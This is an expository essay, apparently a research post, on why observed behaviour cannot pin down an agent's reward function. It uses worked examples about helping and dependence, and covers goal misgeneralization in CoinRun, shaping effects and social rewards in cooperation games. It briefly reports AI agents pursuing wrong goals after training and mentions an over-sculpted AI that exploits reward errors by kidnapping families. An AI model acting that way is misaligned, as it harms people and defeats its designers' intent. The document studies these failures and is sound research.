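Here v can be any function of the state, so there are infinitely many solutions. The simplest sets v to zero and leaves only the logarithm of the policy. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) singles out this case. For the agent that gives its token away 88.1% of the time with β = 2, it assigns −0.06 to giving and −1.06 to keeping. The difference is 1, as under S and A, so the behaviour is the same. But this reward function is an odd candidate for a social instinct,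 because it scores each act by how often the observed agent performs it and does not involve the partner, an onlooker or anyone's feelings. An agent with this reward also has no need to plan ahead, because the formula gives every situation the same long-run value, zero.

One could construct a reward for any set of situations by merely listing what people do in them. This reward would fit human behaviour in those situations perfectly without containing any account of compassion or the wish to be liked. It would be useless in a situation where nobody has recorded what people do.

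Researchers often get around the ambiguity by adopting a convention that picks one reward from the group, such as setting the reward of one chosen action to 0 in every state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows how to compute such a reward efficiently by first estimating the policy and then recovering the reward that the convention selects. It cautions that if the agent does not choose in the way the model assumes, this reward still exists but need not be the agent's own. The choice of convention does not affect predictions of behaviour in the same world, so it cannot help decide whether people have the instinct that the selected reward describes.

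### Helping a partner who may become dependent

S′-redistribution is probably the most troublesome of these changes for social instincts, because the same act of kindness can have different outcomes. Suppose an agent in a simulation can help a partner or ignore them. Helping leaves the partner content 90% of the time and dependent on the agent 10% of the time. Reward function R1 assigns 1 to a content partner and 0 to a dependent one, while R2 assigns 0 to a content partner and 9 to a dependent one. Both assign 0.6 to ignoring the partner. R1 roughly describes someone who wants others to do well, and R2 someone who wants others to need them.

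Helping has an expected value of 0.9 under both rewards, since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 under R1 and 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 under R2. An optimal agent helps under either reward, and a softmax agent with β = 2 helps 64.6% of the time under either. A tester can record who helps whom, and whether each partner ends up content or dependent, for as long as the simulation runs and find no difference.

The agreement holds only for these particular odds:

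| Partner content after help | Worth of helping, R1 | Worth of helping, R2 | Best choice, R1 | Best choice, R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 4.50 | ignore | help |
| 90% (the simulation) | 0.90 | 0.90 | help | help |
| 94% | 0.94 | 0.54 | help | ignore |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | help | ignore |

If help becomes slightly more effective than it was in the simulation, the R2-agent loses interest in helping. If help becomes less effective, the R2-agent becomes keener to help, while the R1-agent stops helping. When help always leaves the partner content, softmax agents help 69.0% of the time under R1 and 23.1% of the time under R2. The two rewards differ even more if the agent discovers a new action that is certain to make the partner dependent. That action earns 0 under R1 and 9 under R2, ten times as much as ordinary help.

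These figures describe agents that have finished learning. While they are still learning, the rewards they experience are quite different. An R1-agent gets 1 nearly every time it helps, but an R2-agent usually gets nothing and occasionally gets 9. The standard deviation of the reward is 0.3 under R1 and 2.7 under R2, so the R2-agent will probably need more experience to learn what helping is worth. A tester who watched the agents learn might notice this, but a policy recorded at the end would not show it.

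### When the dynamics change

Skalse and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.2) that a reward function can fit the training world exactly as well as the true one and still be wrong by any amount in a deployment world with different dynamics. For any true reward function, any two sets of dynamics, and any choice of expected rewards for the state-action pairs whose outcome probabilities differ between the two worlds, some reward function fits the training world equally well and gives exactly those expected rewards in deployment.

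The example shows how the proof works. Let x be the reward for a content partner and y the reward for a dependent one. A candidate fits the simulation if 0.9x + 0.1y = 0.9, so x can take any value as long as y = 9 − 9x. In a world where help always leaves the partner content, helping is worth x. With x = −100 and y = 909, the candidate passes the test but gives helping a reward of −100 in that world. In general, each world gives one equation, and the two equations can always be solved together if the worlds have different lists of probabilities.

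Even a small change in the odds can separate rewards that agree in the simulation. If help leaves the partner content 89% of the time instead of 90%, a reward of 109.9 for a content partner and −980.1 for a dependent one still makes helping worth 0.9 in the simulation, but −10 in the new world. The rewards have to be very large to do this, which suggests limiting their size, something the theorem does not do. If all rewards lie between 0 and 9, a change of one percentage point in the odds can change the value of helping by at most 0.01 × 9 = 0.09. A tester who has good reason to believe that human rewards stay within a certain range can therefore trust a candidate in worlds that differ only slightly from the simulation. But R1 and R2 both lie between 0 and 9, and a shift from 90% to 94% was enough to separate them.

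Skalse and colleagues mention transfer from a simulation to reality as a typical case, since a simulation's dynamics always differ somewhat from those of the real environment. The problem affects any data, including behaviour, that can be computed from the value of each action.

### Rewards that ignore the outcome

Theorem 4.2 depends on letting the reward vary with the state that results from an action. If the reward depends only on the current state and the action, as many papers assume, S′-redistribution is impossible, because helping has a single reward that cannot be spread over different outcomes. In the example, with the reward for ignoring still at 0.6, the reward for helping must be 0.9 whether or not the help does any good.

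This removes the ambiguity by assuming something about the instinct. An agent with a fixed reward of 0.9 for the act of helping would keep helping in a world where help leaves half of its partners dependent, whereas under R1 it should stop. Skalse and colleagues warn that the assumption may or may not be justified when modelling a source of data. It looks doubtful for compassion, because the reward in Byrnes's compassion/spite circuit depends on how the other person seems to feel, which is usually an outcome of one's actions.

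The reward can instead be attached to a state, so that the agent receives it a moment later, on finding the partner content or dependent. The same problem then arises through potential shaping. Suppose that everything returns to the starting situation after each outcome, and that the potential is 1 for a content partner, −9 for a dependent one, and 0 for everything else. Shaping lowers the reward for finding the partner content from 1 to 0 and raises the reward for finding the partner dependent from 0 to 9, which converts R1 into R2. The reward in the starting situation does not change, because the expected next potential after helping is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0, the same as after ignoring.

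This shaping is invisible in behaviour only as long as the odds are 90 to 10. Where help always leaves the partner content, the expected next potential after helping is 1, so helping would have to bring an extra reward of γ for the shaping to stay invisible. R2 contains no such term. It is therefore a shaped version of R1 in the simulation but a different motive elsewhere.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that behaviour determines a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if no non-constant potential has the same expected next value for every action, as the potential in the example does. Whether this condition holds depends entirely on the dynamics. Adding a second way of helping to the example, with 50-50 odds, would rule out that potential and separate R1 from R2. If the reward may also depend on the action, the lecture note finds that the ambiguity remains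 however rich the data are. The economists Magnac and Thesmar established a version of this limit in 2002, before most of the machine learning work, for models of how people make a series of choices.

### Differences that no world reveals

Some differences between rival specifications are harmless because they would not change the agent's choices in any world. Others would change its choices in some worlds, but not in the one where the tester observes it.

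| Difference between two specifications | Social example | When finished agents behave differently |
|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping with the agent's own discount | Extra pleasure when a friend's mood lifts, with a matching cost when it sinks | In no world |
| Optimality-preserving change | Ben's relief is worth 3 or 4 to an agent that never errs | When helping costs 3 instead of 1 |
| S′-redistribution | R1 and R2 | When the odds of an outcome change |
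| Mask of unreachable transitions | S and A while someone sees every gift | When the agent meets the missing situation |

Potential shaping, in the first row, is harmless only if the γ in the formula is the agent's own. Suppose the designers fix Ana's extra rewards at the values worked out above for γ = 0.9, and later make her more patient by raising her discount to 0.99. Leaving Ben cheerful for two steps now brings −0.1 + 0.99 × (−0.1) = −0.199, while upsetting and then consoling him brings −1 + 0.99 × 0.9 = −0.109. Ana therefore does better on these extra rewards by making him miserable first. A designer who adapts a tested agent to longer tasks could make this change without touching the specification. The effect of the discount can also help an observer. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that seeing the agent under two discounts,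 or in sufficiently different environments, can remove the ambiguity.

Shaping can also alter the course of learning. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared an agent that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but has the potential added to its initial estimates of each action's value. The two make the same updates throughout learning and, under a broad class of policies, behave indistinguishably. So a specification with an innate pleasure in a friend's good mood can produce the same behaviour as one with no such pleasure but an innate expectation that cheerful friends are good to be around. Byrnes's account rules out the second kind because he thinks the learning part of the brain starts with random connections, but behaviour alone could not confirm this.

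If two agents start from the same estimates, however, shaping can make them behave visibly differently during training. Some of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid worlds contained lava, which ended the run. Potentials must be zero in any final state, or shaping can change which policy is best. With a potential based on the straight-line distance to the goal, an agent halfway there had a potential of about −0.5, so stepping into the lava gave it an immediate +0.5, compared with about +0.12 for the best step forward. The extra rewards add up to the same total over a whole run whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so the lava is never the best choice. Even so, agents with this potential died in the lava more than twice as often early in training. Similarly, a social agent whose potential is low while its friend is miserable would get an immediate extra reward from anything that permanently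 ends the relationship.

### Worlds with other agents in them

A partner in a simulated social world is usually an agent too, so its habits are part of the dynamics Ana faces. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies a leader and a follower who makes softmax choices. The follower's behaviour reveals only its average reward over the leader's mix of actions, and even that only up to a constant. If the leader is friendly 90% of the time and hostile 10% of the time, the calculation is the same as for the content and dependent partner. Many different pairs of rewards, one for dealing with a friendly leader and one for dealing with a hostile one, have the same average. These pairs can predict different behaviour once the leader's habits change, which is likely if the leader goes on learning. Where exact recovery is impossible, the paper's goal is a reward that approximately preserves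 how the agents treat each other.

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives a more hopeful result for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Under its assumptions about the form of the reward, exactly one reward function fits the players' behaviour if and only if that behaviour meets a rank condition. Roughly, their choices must supply as many independent equations as there are unknown numbers. A tester could check such a condition before trusting an answer. But helping a friend is not a game of that kind, so the result would need to be extended before it applied to compassion.

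### Putting a number on the risk

The theorems of Skalse and colleagues show whether two candidates could lead to different results in a given use, but not how much the difference would matter. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a way to measure this. They point out that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the set that fits the data and treat it as the true one. They propose instead to make the choice whose worst loss across all the rewards in the set is smallest. If even that loss is too large, the data are not informative enough for the intended use.

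Suppose R1 and R2 are the only candidates left after the test, and the agent will be deployed where help always leaves the partner content. Always helping loses nothing if R1 is true and 0.6 if R2 is true. Always ignoring the partner loses 0.4 if R1 is true and nothing if R2 is true. The best compromise is to help 40% of the time, which loses 0.24 in either case. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the use, but the tester at least knows its size before deployment.

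The rule gives a stranger answer once the agent can also make the partner dependent for certain. Doing so loses 0.9 if R1 is true, because the agent gives up ordinary help, while sticking to ordinary help loses 8.1 if R2 is true. Making the partner dependent 90% of the time gives the smallest worst loss, 0.81. The large rewards in R2 dominate the calculation, although a designer who wanted a compassionate agent would try to avoid R2. Lazzati and Metelli's method measures loss by each candidate's own standards, so it suits someone who wants to satisfy the true reward function, whatever it turns out to be. Someone who hopes that function is a kind one has to find out which candidate people have.

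## How learning hides differences between innate rewards

The theorems about reward identifiability mostly describe agents that have finished learning. An agent growing up in a simulated world still has to learn what brings reward, and it plans using what it has learned so far. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes gives the example of a highly addictive drug. A person's innate reward function would treat taking the drug as good, but many people never try it because their learned value function rates the plan as bad. The innate reward would affect their later choices only if they took the drug and the experience revised their estimate. Some people who are already addicted take medicines such as naltrexone, which in effect change the reward function to agree with the value function.

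Animals show the same delay. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment by Balleine in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. One group then ate until full. While the lever delivered nothing, the full rats pressed it as often as the hungry ones. When pressing brought food again, the full rats stopped after a few trials. They had only ever eaten this food when hungry, so they had to eat it when full to learn that it was no longer worth the effort.

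Behaviour reveals a reward function only through what the agent has learned from it. Two different rewards can train the same values, and one reward can train more than one set of values.

### A partner who eats and smiles

Consider two invented specifications. The feeding reward gives an agent 1 whenever its partner has eaten, and the smile reward gives it 1 whenever its partner smiles. The agent notices both features, fed and smiling, and keeps a weight for each. It values a partner's condition at the sum of the weights of the features present. After each meeting it adjusts those weights:

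new weight = old weight + 0.1 × (reward − value)

In the simulation, partners smile when they have eaten and at no other time. Both weights start at 0. The first meeting brings an unexpected reward of 1, so both weights rise to 0.1. At the second meeting the value is 0.2, which is 0.8 below the reward, so both weights rise to 0.18. They level off at 0.5 each. This happens under either reward, because both rewards arrive at the same moments. The two agents then behave alike, and a tester who read their learned weights would find no difference there either.

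A second agent with the feeding reward spends its early life feeding partners in the dark, where it cannot see their faces. Its weight for a partner being fed rises to 1. When the lights come on, it already values a fed partner at 1, the same as the reward it gets, so it has no error to learn from and its weight for smiling stays at 0. Psychologists call this blocking.

| Agent | Values a partner who is fed and smiling | Fed, not smiling | Smiling, not fed |
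|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding reward, raised in the light | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Smile reward, raised in the light | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Feeding reward, raised first in the dark | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All three agents behave alike in the simulation. Outside it, the two with different instincts behave more alike than the two with the same instinct. A tester who sorted the agents by their reactions to an unsmiling partner would group them by upbringing, and could easily mistake the difference in upbringing for a difference in instinct.

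### CoinRun

In the best-known experiment on this problem, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*) trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels, and the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization because the agent kept its abilities in the new levels but used them to pursue the wrong goal.

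The reward function in CoinRun correctly rewarded the agent for getting the coin, but the agent learned to go right. A reward for reaching the end of the level would have come at almost the same moments in training and would presumably have produced much the same agent.

A success rate alone can hide an agent's failure to learn to seek the coin, because an agent running right often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the training and found that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that even this small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than seeking the coin.

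Very little variety in the coin's position was enough to change the result. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level produced an agent that could handle coins anywhere. The original 100,000 levels varied a great deal, but the coin's position never changed. More variety was needed in mazes, where Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to reach cheese placed within a region in the upper right corner. The mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

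They also examined the CoinRun agent's two learned parts, a value function and a policy trained with its help. The value function gave its highest estimates at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall passable, an agent that followed those estimates should have stayed beside the wall, but the CoinRun agent walked through it in all 114 cases. The same reward had trained the value function to rate positions near the wall highly and the policy to move right. Byrnes thinks people plan by consulting their value function, which this agent doesn't do, so the mismatch may be smaller in a brain-like agent. Still, a tester may not be able to predict what an agent will do even from a full record of its values.

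### Training on the levels that expose the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare informative levels have so little effect. They call a level distinguishing if an agent can do badly on the true goal there by pursuing the wrong one. For example, a mouse that always runs to the top left corner does badly only when the cheese is somewhere else, so those levels are distinguishing.

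Suppose that returns run from 0 to 1 and that a share α of the training levels is distinguishing, meaning that the cheese has moved. A corner-seeking mouse loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the others, so it loses at most α on average. Training only finds a policy within some margin ε of the best, so it can produce this mouse if α is no larger than ε. For example, if 1% of levels are distinguishing and the margin is 0.02, training can produce a mouse that fails in every level where the cheese has moved. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often it does.

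The remedy they study is to train against regret, the gap between what the agent earned in a level and the most it could have earned there. Under this objective, called minimax expected regret, an adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret is largest, and the agent tries to minimize that regret. A corner-seeking mouse has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary chooses those levels more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the best on this objective is also within ε of the best in deployment, whatever the mix of levels, as long as the adversary could have chosen those levels.

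They tested this in three small grid worlds, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels produced the wrong goal until that share reached about 10% in two of the worlds and about 1% in the third. The regret-based methods generally needed a smaller share. Training with the strongest adversary, which could edit levels and had access to exact regret, produced the right goal in every world at every share above zero. When the share was zero, regret-based training worked only if the edits could create distinguishing levels.

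In practice, training has to estimate regret, and the estimates can be wrong. In a world of keys and chests, the agent earns reward only by opening chests. High returns were hard to reach by chance in levels with few chests, so the regret estimates for those levels were misleading. Training with the editing adversary, which relied on these estimates, did worse than ordinary training.

The same idea could help compare social instincts. The two agents raised in the light each value an unsmiling fed partner at 0.5. If keeping the food is worth 0.6 and they always choose the option they value more, both keep it. Under the feeding reward this is a mistake, earning 0.4 less than feeding the partner, so the adversary would keep presenting unsmiling partners until the agent learned to feed them. Under the smile reward keeping the food is correct, and the agent would learn nothing new from that offer,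 so the two agents would end up behaving differently.

But the method measures regret by each agent's own reward function, so it can show how two candidate rewards differ without showing which one people have. It also assumes that the reward is right in the rare situations and that the simulator can produce them. For example, an adversary can't find a partner who eats without smiling if no world in the simulator contains one.

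### How much the history matters

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the effect of upbringing much more systematically. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents had one goal throughout, and another 96 learned one goal and then a second. They then placed each agent in 276 kinds of maze, each containing a different pair of objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

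Nothing in the training determined how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar objects, yet the agents had fairly consistent preferences. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. In 89.7% of held-out pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

These preferences depended on the agents' training history. Agents still liked a feature of the first goal after the second stage of training, even if the second goal lacked that feature. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to like it more and learned much less about the second goal's new features. The agent that learned to feed partners in the dark showed the same pattern. Swapping the order of two goals that shared a feature could change the agent's final preferences considerably.

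The preferences also depended on the learner. Brown and Young's agents generalised more by shape than by colour, but in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. It is therefore hard to predict which aspect of a reward an agent will come to prefer. Brown and Young suspect that the kind of network affects this, so two testers running the same specification on different networks could get different social agents.

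In the second half of their paper, they simulated how ten numbers, one for each feature, would change during training, and used these to predict the preferences of 298 agents. When they fitted this model to agents trained in one stage, it also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order accounts for only a small part of the variation. Each agent had only one training run, with one algorithm in one type of maze, and social upbringing is far more complicated than two stages of training with objects. Still, a tester who could predict how an upbringing changes values might be able to subtract that effect and learn more about the underlying instincts.

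### When learning continues after the test

The two agents raised in the light leave the test with identical weights of 0.5 and 0.5. Suppose they then meet only partners who eat without smiling for a while. Both agents value feeding such a partner at 0.5, the same as keeping the food, so under the softmax rule with β = 2 they at first feed their partner half the time. Each meal they give brings 1 under the feeding reward and 0 under the smile reward, so their learned values start to differ.

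| Meals given to unsmiling partners | Feeding reward: value of feeding | Feeds | Smile reward: value of feeding | Feeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50.0% | 0.50 | 50.0% |
| 10 | 0.83 | 65.7% | 0.17 | 34.3% |
| 20 | 0.94 | 70.7% | 0.06 | 29.3% |
| Very many | 1.00 | 73.1% | 0.00 | 26.9% |

If two agents have the same values but different reward functions, their values diverge even when nobody changes their code, because new experience pulls each agent's values towards its own reward function.

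The drift happens only if the agent tries the act. If keeping the food were worth 0.6 and both agents always chose the option that looked better, neither would ever feed an unsmiling partner. The agent with the feeding reward would never learn that doing so gives it a reward of 1. Agents with different rewards can therefore behave alike for a very long time, until an accident or a period of experimenting makes their behavior diverge.

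### Generalization upstream and downstream of the reward

Byrnes's spider example helps explain which learned reactions will last. The genome can build a detector for a big spider in plain view, but it has no direct way to detect one that is nearby but out of sight.

The resemblance between the two situations may affect only what the person has learned to expect, which Byrnes calls generalization downstream of the reward signal. In that case, the thought of an unseen spider is unpleasant at first because it involves many of the same concepts as seeing one. But no negative reward arrives while the spider is out of sight, so the learning algorithm gradually comes to distinguish the two situations. Closing their eyes would eventually make the person feel better.

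Byrnes thinks that human brains also generalise upstream of the reward signal, because the short-term predictors feed into the reward function. So thinking about an unseen spider or a distant friend in trouble keeps triggering real negative reward.

One social specification might make a friend's misery unpleasant only when the friend is present, while another makes thinking about it unpleasant too. Agents with either specification would worry about an absent friend at first. With a learning rate of 0.1, as in the feeding example, the first agent's worry falls to 0.9⁷ ≈ 48% of its original strength after seven such occasions without negative reward, while the second agent's worry stays the same. A test would miss this difference if friends were seldom apart or if it recorded only the first few separations.

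Upstream generalization also makes the reward itself depend on upbringing. The predictors in Byrnes's specification are learned, so two agents running the same code could get rewards from different thoughts. A tester who knows the code still does not know everything the agent finds rewarding.

### Over-sculpting and under-sculpting

Byrnes compares learning to sculpting, because it carves an agent's motivations into a closer and closer approximation of the reward it can expect. An over-sculpted agent fits its reward function so well that it exploits the function's errors, like the AI that kidnaps people's families. To prevent this, Byrnes prefers the idea of limiting particular kinds of update in particular situations, although he has no complete solution. He thinks it would be too crude to simply stop sculpting at some point, for example by setting the learning rate for desires to zero after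 a fixed time.

Stopping learning early leaves an under-sculpted agent, whose desires depend on the path its learning took, like those of the agent raised in the dark. It also has to decide what its desires mean in situations it never learned about, a problem known as concept extrapolation. *CoinRun* (2023) tested an algorithm designed for this problem. The agent trained in the ordinary levels, then kept learning without reward information in levels where the coin was elsewhere. It turned back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. How an under-sculpted agent behaves depends on its extrapolation method as well as its reward function.

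The tester therefore wants as much sculpting as possible, because an agent that has learned its reward function thoroughly reveals more about it, including its errors. The designer, however, may want to stop while the agent's motives still look decent. Freezing the two agents from the feeding example at 0.5 and 0.5 would keep them permanently interchangeable, but neither would be acting on the instinct that its specification describes.

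### Whether social rewards are themselves learned

Byrnes assumes that drives such as Approval Reward are innate. Rigoli's review argues that people also acquire new wants, which then guide decisions alongside the innate ones. It discusses two ways this happens.

The first is conditioned reinforcement. Rats that have repeatedly seen a cue before getting food will later press a lever that only makes the cue appear. Rigoli concludes from a 2005 experiment by Parkinson and colleagues that the cue becomes valuable to the rats in itself, and not only as a sign of food. The experimenters gave rats a chemical that made them sick together with the sugar water they had learned to associate with the cue. If the rats had wanted the cue only because it signaled sugar water, they should then have lost interest in it, but they kept pressing.

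The second is imitative incentive learning, in which someone comes to want what they see another person seeking. A child with no instinct for prestige might learn to value it by growing up among people who pursue it.

Suppose an agent has no innate approval drive, but its caregivers always praise it just before they feed it. Praise becomes a conditioned reinforcer, and the agent seeks it much as an agent with Approval Reward would. If its companions also seek approval, imitation may strengthen the habit. A specification without an approval drive is therefore a rival to Byrnes's, and it may pass simulation tests in which praise and care go together.

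An innate drive and an acquired one might become distinguishable if caregivers fed the agent in silence, or if praise stopped leading to anything else. An innate drive would survive these changes, but it is less clear whether an acquired one would. Parkinson's rats stayed interested in the cue after the original reason for their interest had gone, but a learner that stores a value for the cue would do the same until it had enough experience of the cue without the food. In the 1992 experiment, rats changed their behaviour quickly once they had the relevant experience. So the result with the sick rats doesn't settle whether such a cue keeps its value permanently.

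The disagreement is partly about what "reward function" means. Rigoli uses the term for everything a person wants for its own sake, including what they have learned to want. Byrnes uses it only for the innate rule, so he would presumably count the rats' cue as part of the value function. Rigoli also accepts that some social motives are innate, because very young children spontaneously help, seek bonds and collaborate with adults in every culture researchers have studied. The open question is which social drives are innate.

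Studying children has limits too. *A General, Evolution-Inspired Reward Function for Social Robotics* (2022), which proposes a reward for robots based on people's facial expressions and voices, warns that skills that come from genes may be indistinguishable from those children learn as they mature. It recommends studying infants and what cultures have in common. But even infants, according to the paper, probably began learning to recognise emotion in voices before birth.

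### Different social rewards in Clean Up and Harvest

Researchers have given simulated agents many different social rewards, mostly to get them to cooperate. In two of the standard games, Clean Up and Harvest, agents collect apples. In Clean Up, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, which earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when fewer remain nearby, and a patch never recovers once the agents have stripped it. Purely selfish learners do badly in both games.

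*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier work. In 2018, Edward Hughes and colleagues gave agents inequity aversion, a penalty for earning much more than everyone else, and the agents learned to clean the river in the game Clean Up. In 2019, Jaques and colleagues rewarded agents for having a large effect on what others did next. That reward does not depend on anyone's welfare, but it also led to cooperation in Clean Up. In 2020, McKee and colleagues used social value orientation, which makes an agent seek a particular ratio between its own rewards and those of others. Groups with a mixture of orientations earned more in total than uniform groups. Other researchers got agents to clean by rewarding them for matching how nice their partners were, or by giving them random and uncertain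 preferences about others.

All of these rewards pass a test of whether agents learn to cooperate in Clean Up, even though they are very different accounts of human motives.

A benevolent agent gets a bonus proportional to what others have, and an inequity-averse agent gets a penalty proportional to the gap between itself and others. Suppose there are two agents and every weight is 0.5. If you have 10 apples and your partner has 6, another apple for your partner adds 0.5 to your reward under either rule. If you have 6 and your partner has 10, the same apple adds 0.5 under benevolence but subtracts 0.5 under inequity aversion. The rules also differ when you are ahead and eat an apple yourself, because inequity aversion penalizes the wider gap.

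In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) compared benevolence, social value orientation and inequity aversion in three games. They mainly wanted to know whether agents could cooperate without direct access to each other's rewards. Each agent learned to predict its own reward and used the prediction to judge how well others were doing. For each setting, they tuned the weights on a few runs and then trained new agents on eight more.

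The third game, Escape Room, requires some agents to pull a lever, losing 1 each, so that others can leave through a door and earn 10 each. With five agents, three have to pull, so the best possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. Selfish agents earn 0. The best benevolent agents and the best inequity-averse agents both reached the optimum, and in both cases the same agents kept pulling the lever. In that game, neither the total nor the division of labour would distinguish the two motives.

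The innate rewards did lead to different results in Clean Up, though the total harvests were fairly close. Benevolent agents with access to each other's true rewards gathered about 1,530 apples. The richest agent ate a third of them and hardly cleaned, while the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. Inequity-averse agents that had to predict each other's rewards gathered about 12% fewer apples, but each did about a fifth of the cleaning and got about a fifth of the apples.

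The gap was much wider in Harvest, where agents can also fire a beam that takes 50 from the target's reward. Inequity-averse agents with access to true rewards either almost stopped harvesting or fired at each other, and ended with an average total of −1,935. The best benevolent agents that relied on predictions earned about twice as much as selfish ones. However, a control whose added reward did not depend on other agents scored highest on a measure that favors both high and equal returns.

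These results also depend heavily on the learning algorithm. When Mohamed and colleagues applied inequity aversion directly to the policy updates and left the reward unchanged, the agents never escaped in Escape Room. Adding an estimate of others' future prospects helped inequity-averse agents in Clean Up when they could see the whole map, but ruined their cooperation when they could see only part of it. A tester who changed the algorithm between runs could mistake such effects for differences in instinct. Tuning the weights for the highest total also makes the candidates look more alike, because it pushes every kind of agent towards successful cooperation.

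Other recent work gives further examples of tests that can miss differences. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), all the methods produced high equality in Harvest, but inequity-averse agents had left hardly any apples by the end of the game, while agents that combined altruism with fairness kept earning at a nearly constant rate. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) introduces versions of Harvest with unequal agents, such as five that earn half the usual reward per apple and five that earn one and a half times the usual reward. A dislike of unequal results and a dislike of unfair ones would lead to much the same behavior among identical agents, but could lead to different behavior among unequal ones.

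Hughes and colleagues came closest to a test that could separate drives. In their experiment, groups of people playing Clean Up cooperated when players could recognise each other and keep track of who had cleaned, but failed to when everyone was anonymous. The researchers then built agents whose reward fell when they had a worse reputation than their peers and, to a lesser extent, when others took advantage of them. These agents showed the same difference, and like people they took turns at cleaning. Hughes and colleagues think it very unlikely that anonymity would affect agents with inequity aversion or social value orientation, because their cooperation doesn't depend on identifying individuals. This resembles the contrast between the token-givers who care about the partner and those who care about being seen. Hughes and colleagues do not claim that reputation is the only motive that could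 produce this pattern.

No one seems to have compared trained agents outside the games in which they learned. Mohamed and colleagues trained new agents for each game, so their results show what each reward teaches in a particular game, but not what an agent trained with the benevolence reward in Clean Up would do if moved to Harvest with its values intact. Brown and Young's procedure would suit this question, with social situations in place of pairs of objects. The CoinRun results suggest that after enough time in Clean Up, an agent may value a clean river for itself, whichever social reward first led it to clean the river.

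## Evidence from nerve circuits and animal instincts

So far, the evidence that rival rewards can produce similar behavior has come from invented examples, theorems and simulated agents. Biologists have found a parallel in real nervous systems. The best-studied case is a small circuit in crabs and lobsters that moves part of the stomach. When researchers heated this circuit far beyond its normal temperature range, circuits that had looked alike in different animals began to behave differently.

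### Twenty million versions of one circuit

A cluster of neurons called the stomatogastric ganglion produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three kinds of cell fire bursts of impulses in turn. The pacemaker cells (one AB neuron and two PD neurons) fire first, then the LP neuron, then five to eight PY neurons. The pacemaker cells inhibit the others, which fire as they rebound from the inhibition, and the LP neuron rebounds sooner than the PY neurons.

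Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) wanted to know how precisely an animal has to set the properties of these cells to get a normal rhythm. They built a computer model with one cell for the pacemaker, one for LP and one for all the PY neurons, joined by seven inhibitory synapses. From an earlier database of almost 1.7 million model neurons, they picked five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY that behaved like the real cells in isolation. Four of the synapses could have any of five strengths, from 0 to 100 nanosiemens (a unit of electrical conductance). The three synapses onto PY could have any of six. The number of possible circuits is therefore

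5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000

They simulated all of them, which took several months. In 4,047,375 networks, or 20%, the cells fired in the right order, with a pause after the pacemaker's burst. The researchers then checked 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, against recordings from 99 lobsters. A network passed only if every feature fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. For example, one cycle had to last between 0.95 and 2.07 seconds. This left 452,516 networks, or 2.2% of all those simulated.

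The test rejected almost 98% of the candidates, but those that passed had very little else in common. They included all 150 combinations of the model cells, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from 0 to 100 nanosiemens. The test narrowed down only the synapse from LP to PY, which had to be weak, as it is in real animals. It exceeded 3 nanosiemens in just 0.1% of the networks that passed.

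Requiring a closer match in behaviour did not narrow the synapse strengths much. Prinz and colleagues chose a fast, a medium and a slow network and found 534, 633 and 207 others, respectively, that came within 10% of them on all 15 features. Most of the synapse strengths still covered the whole range tested. The counts of matching networks depend on how many strengths the researchers tried, so they do not measure how many workable circuits exist.

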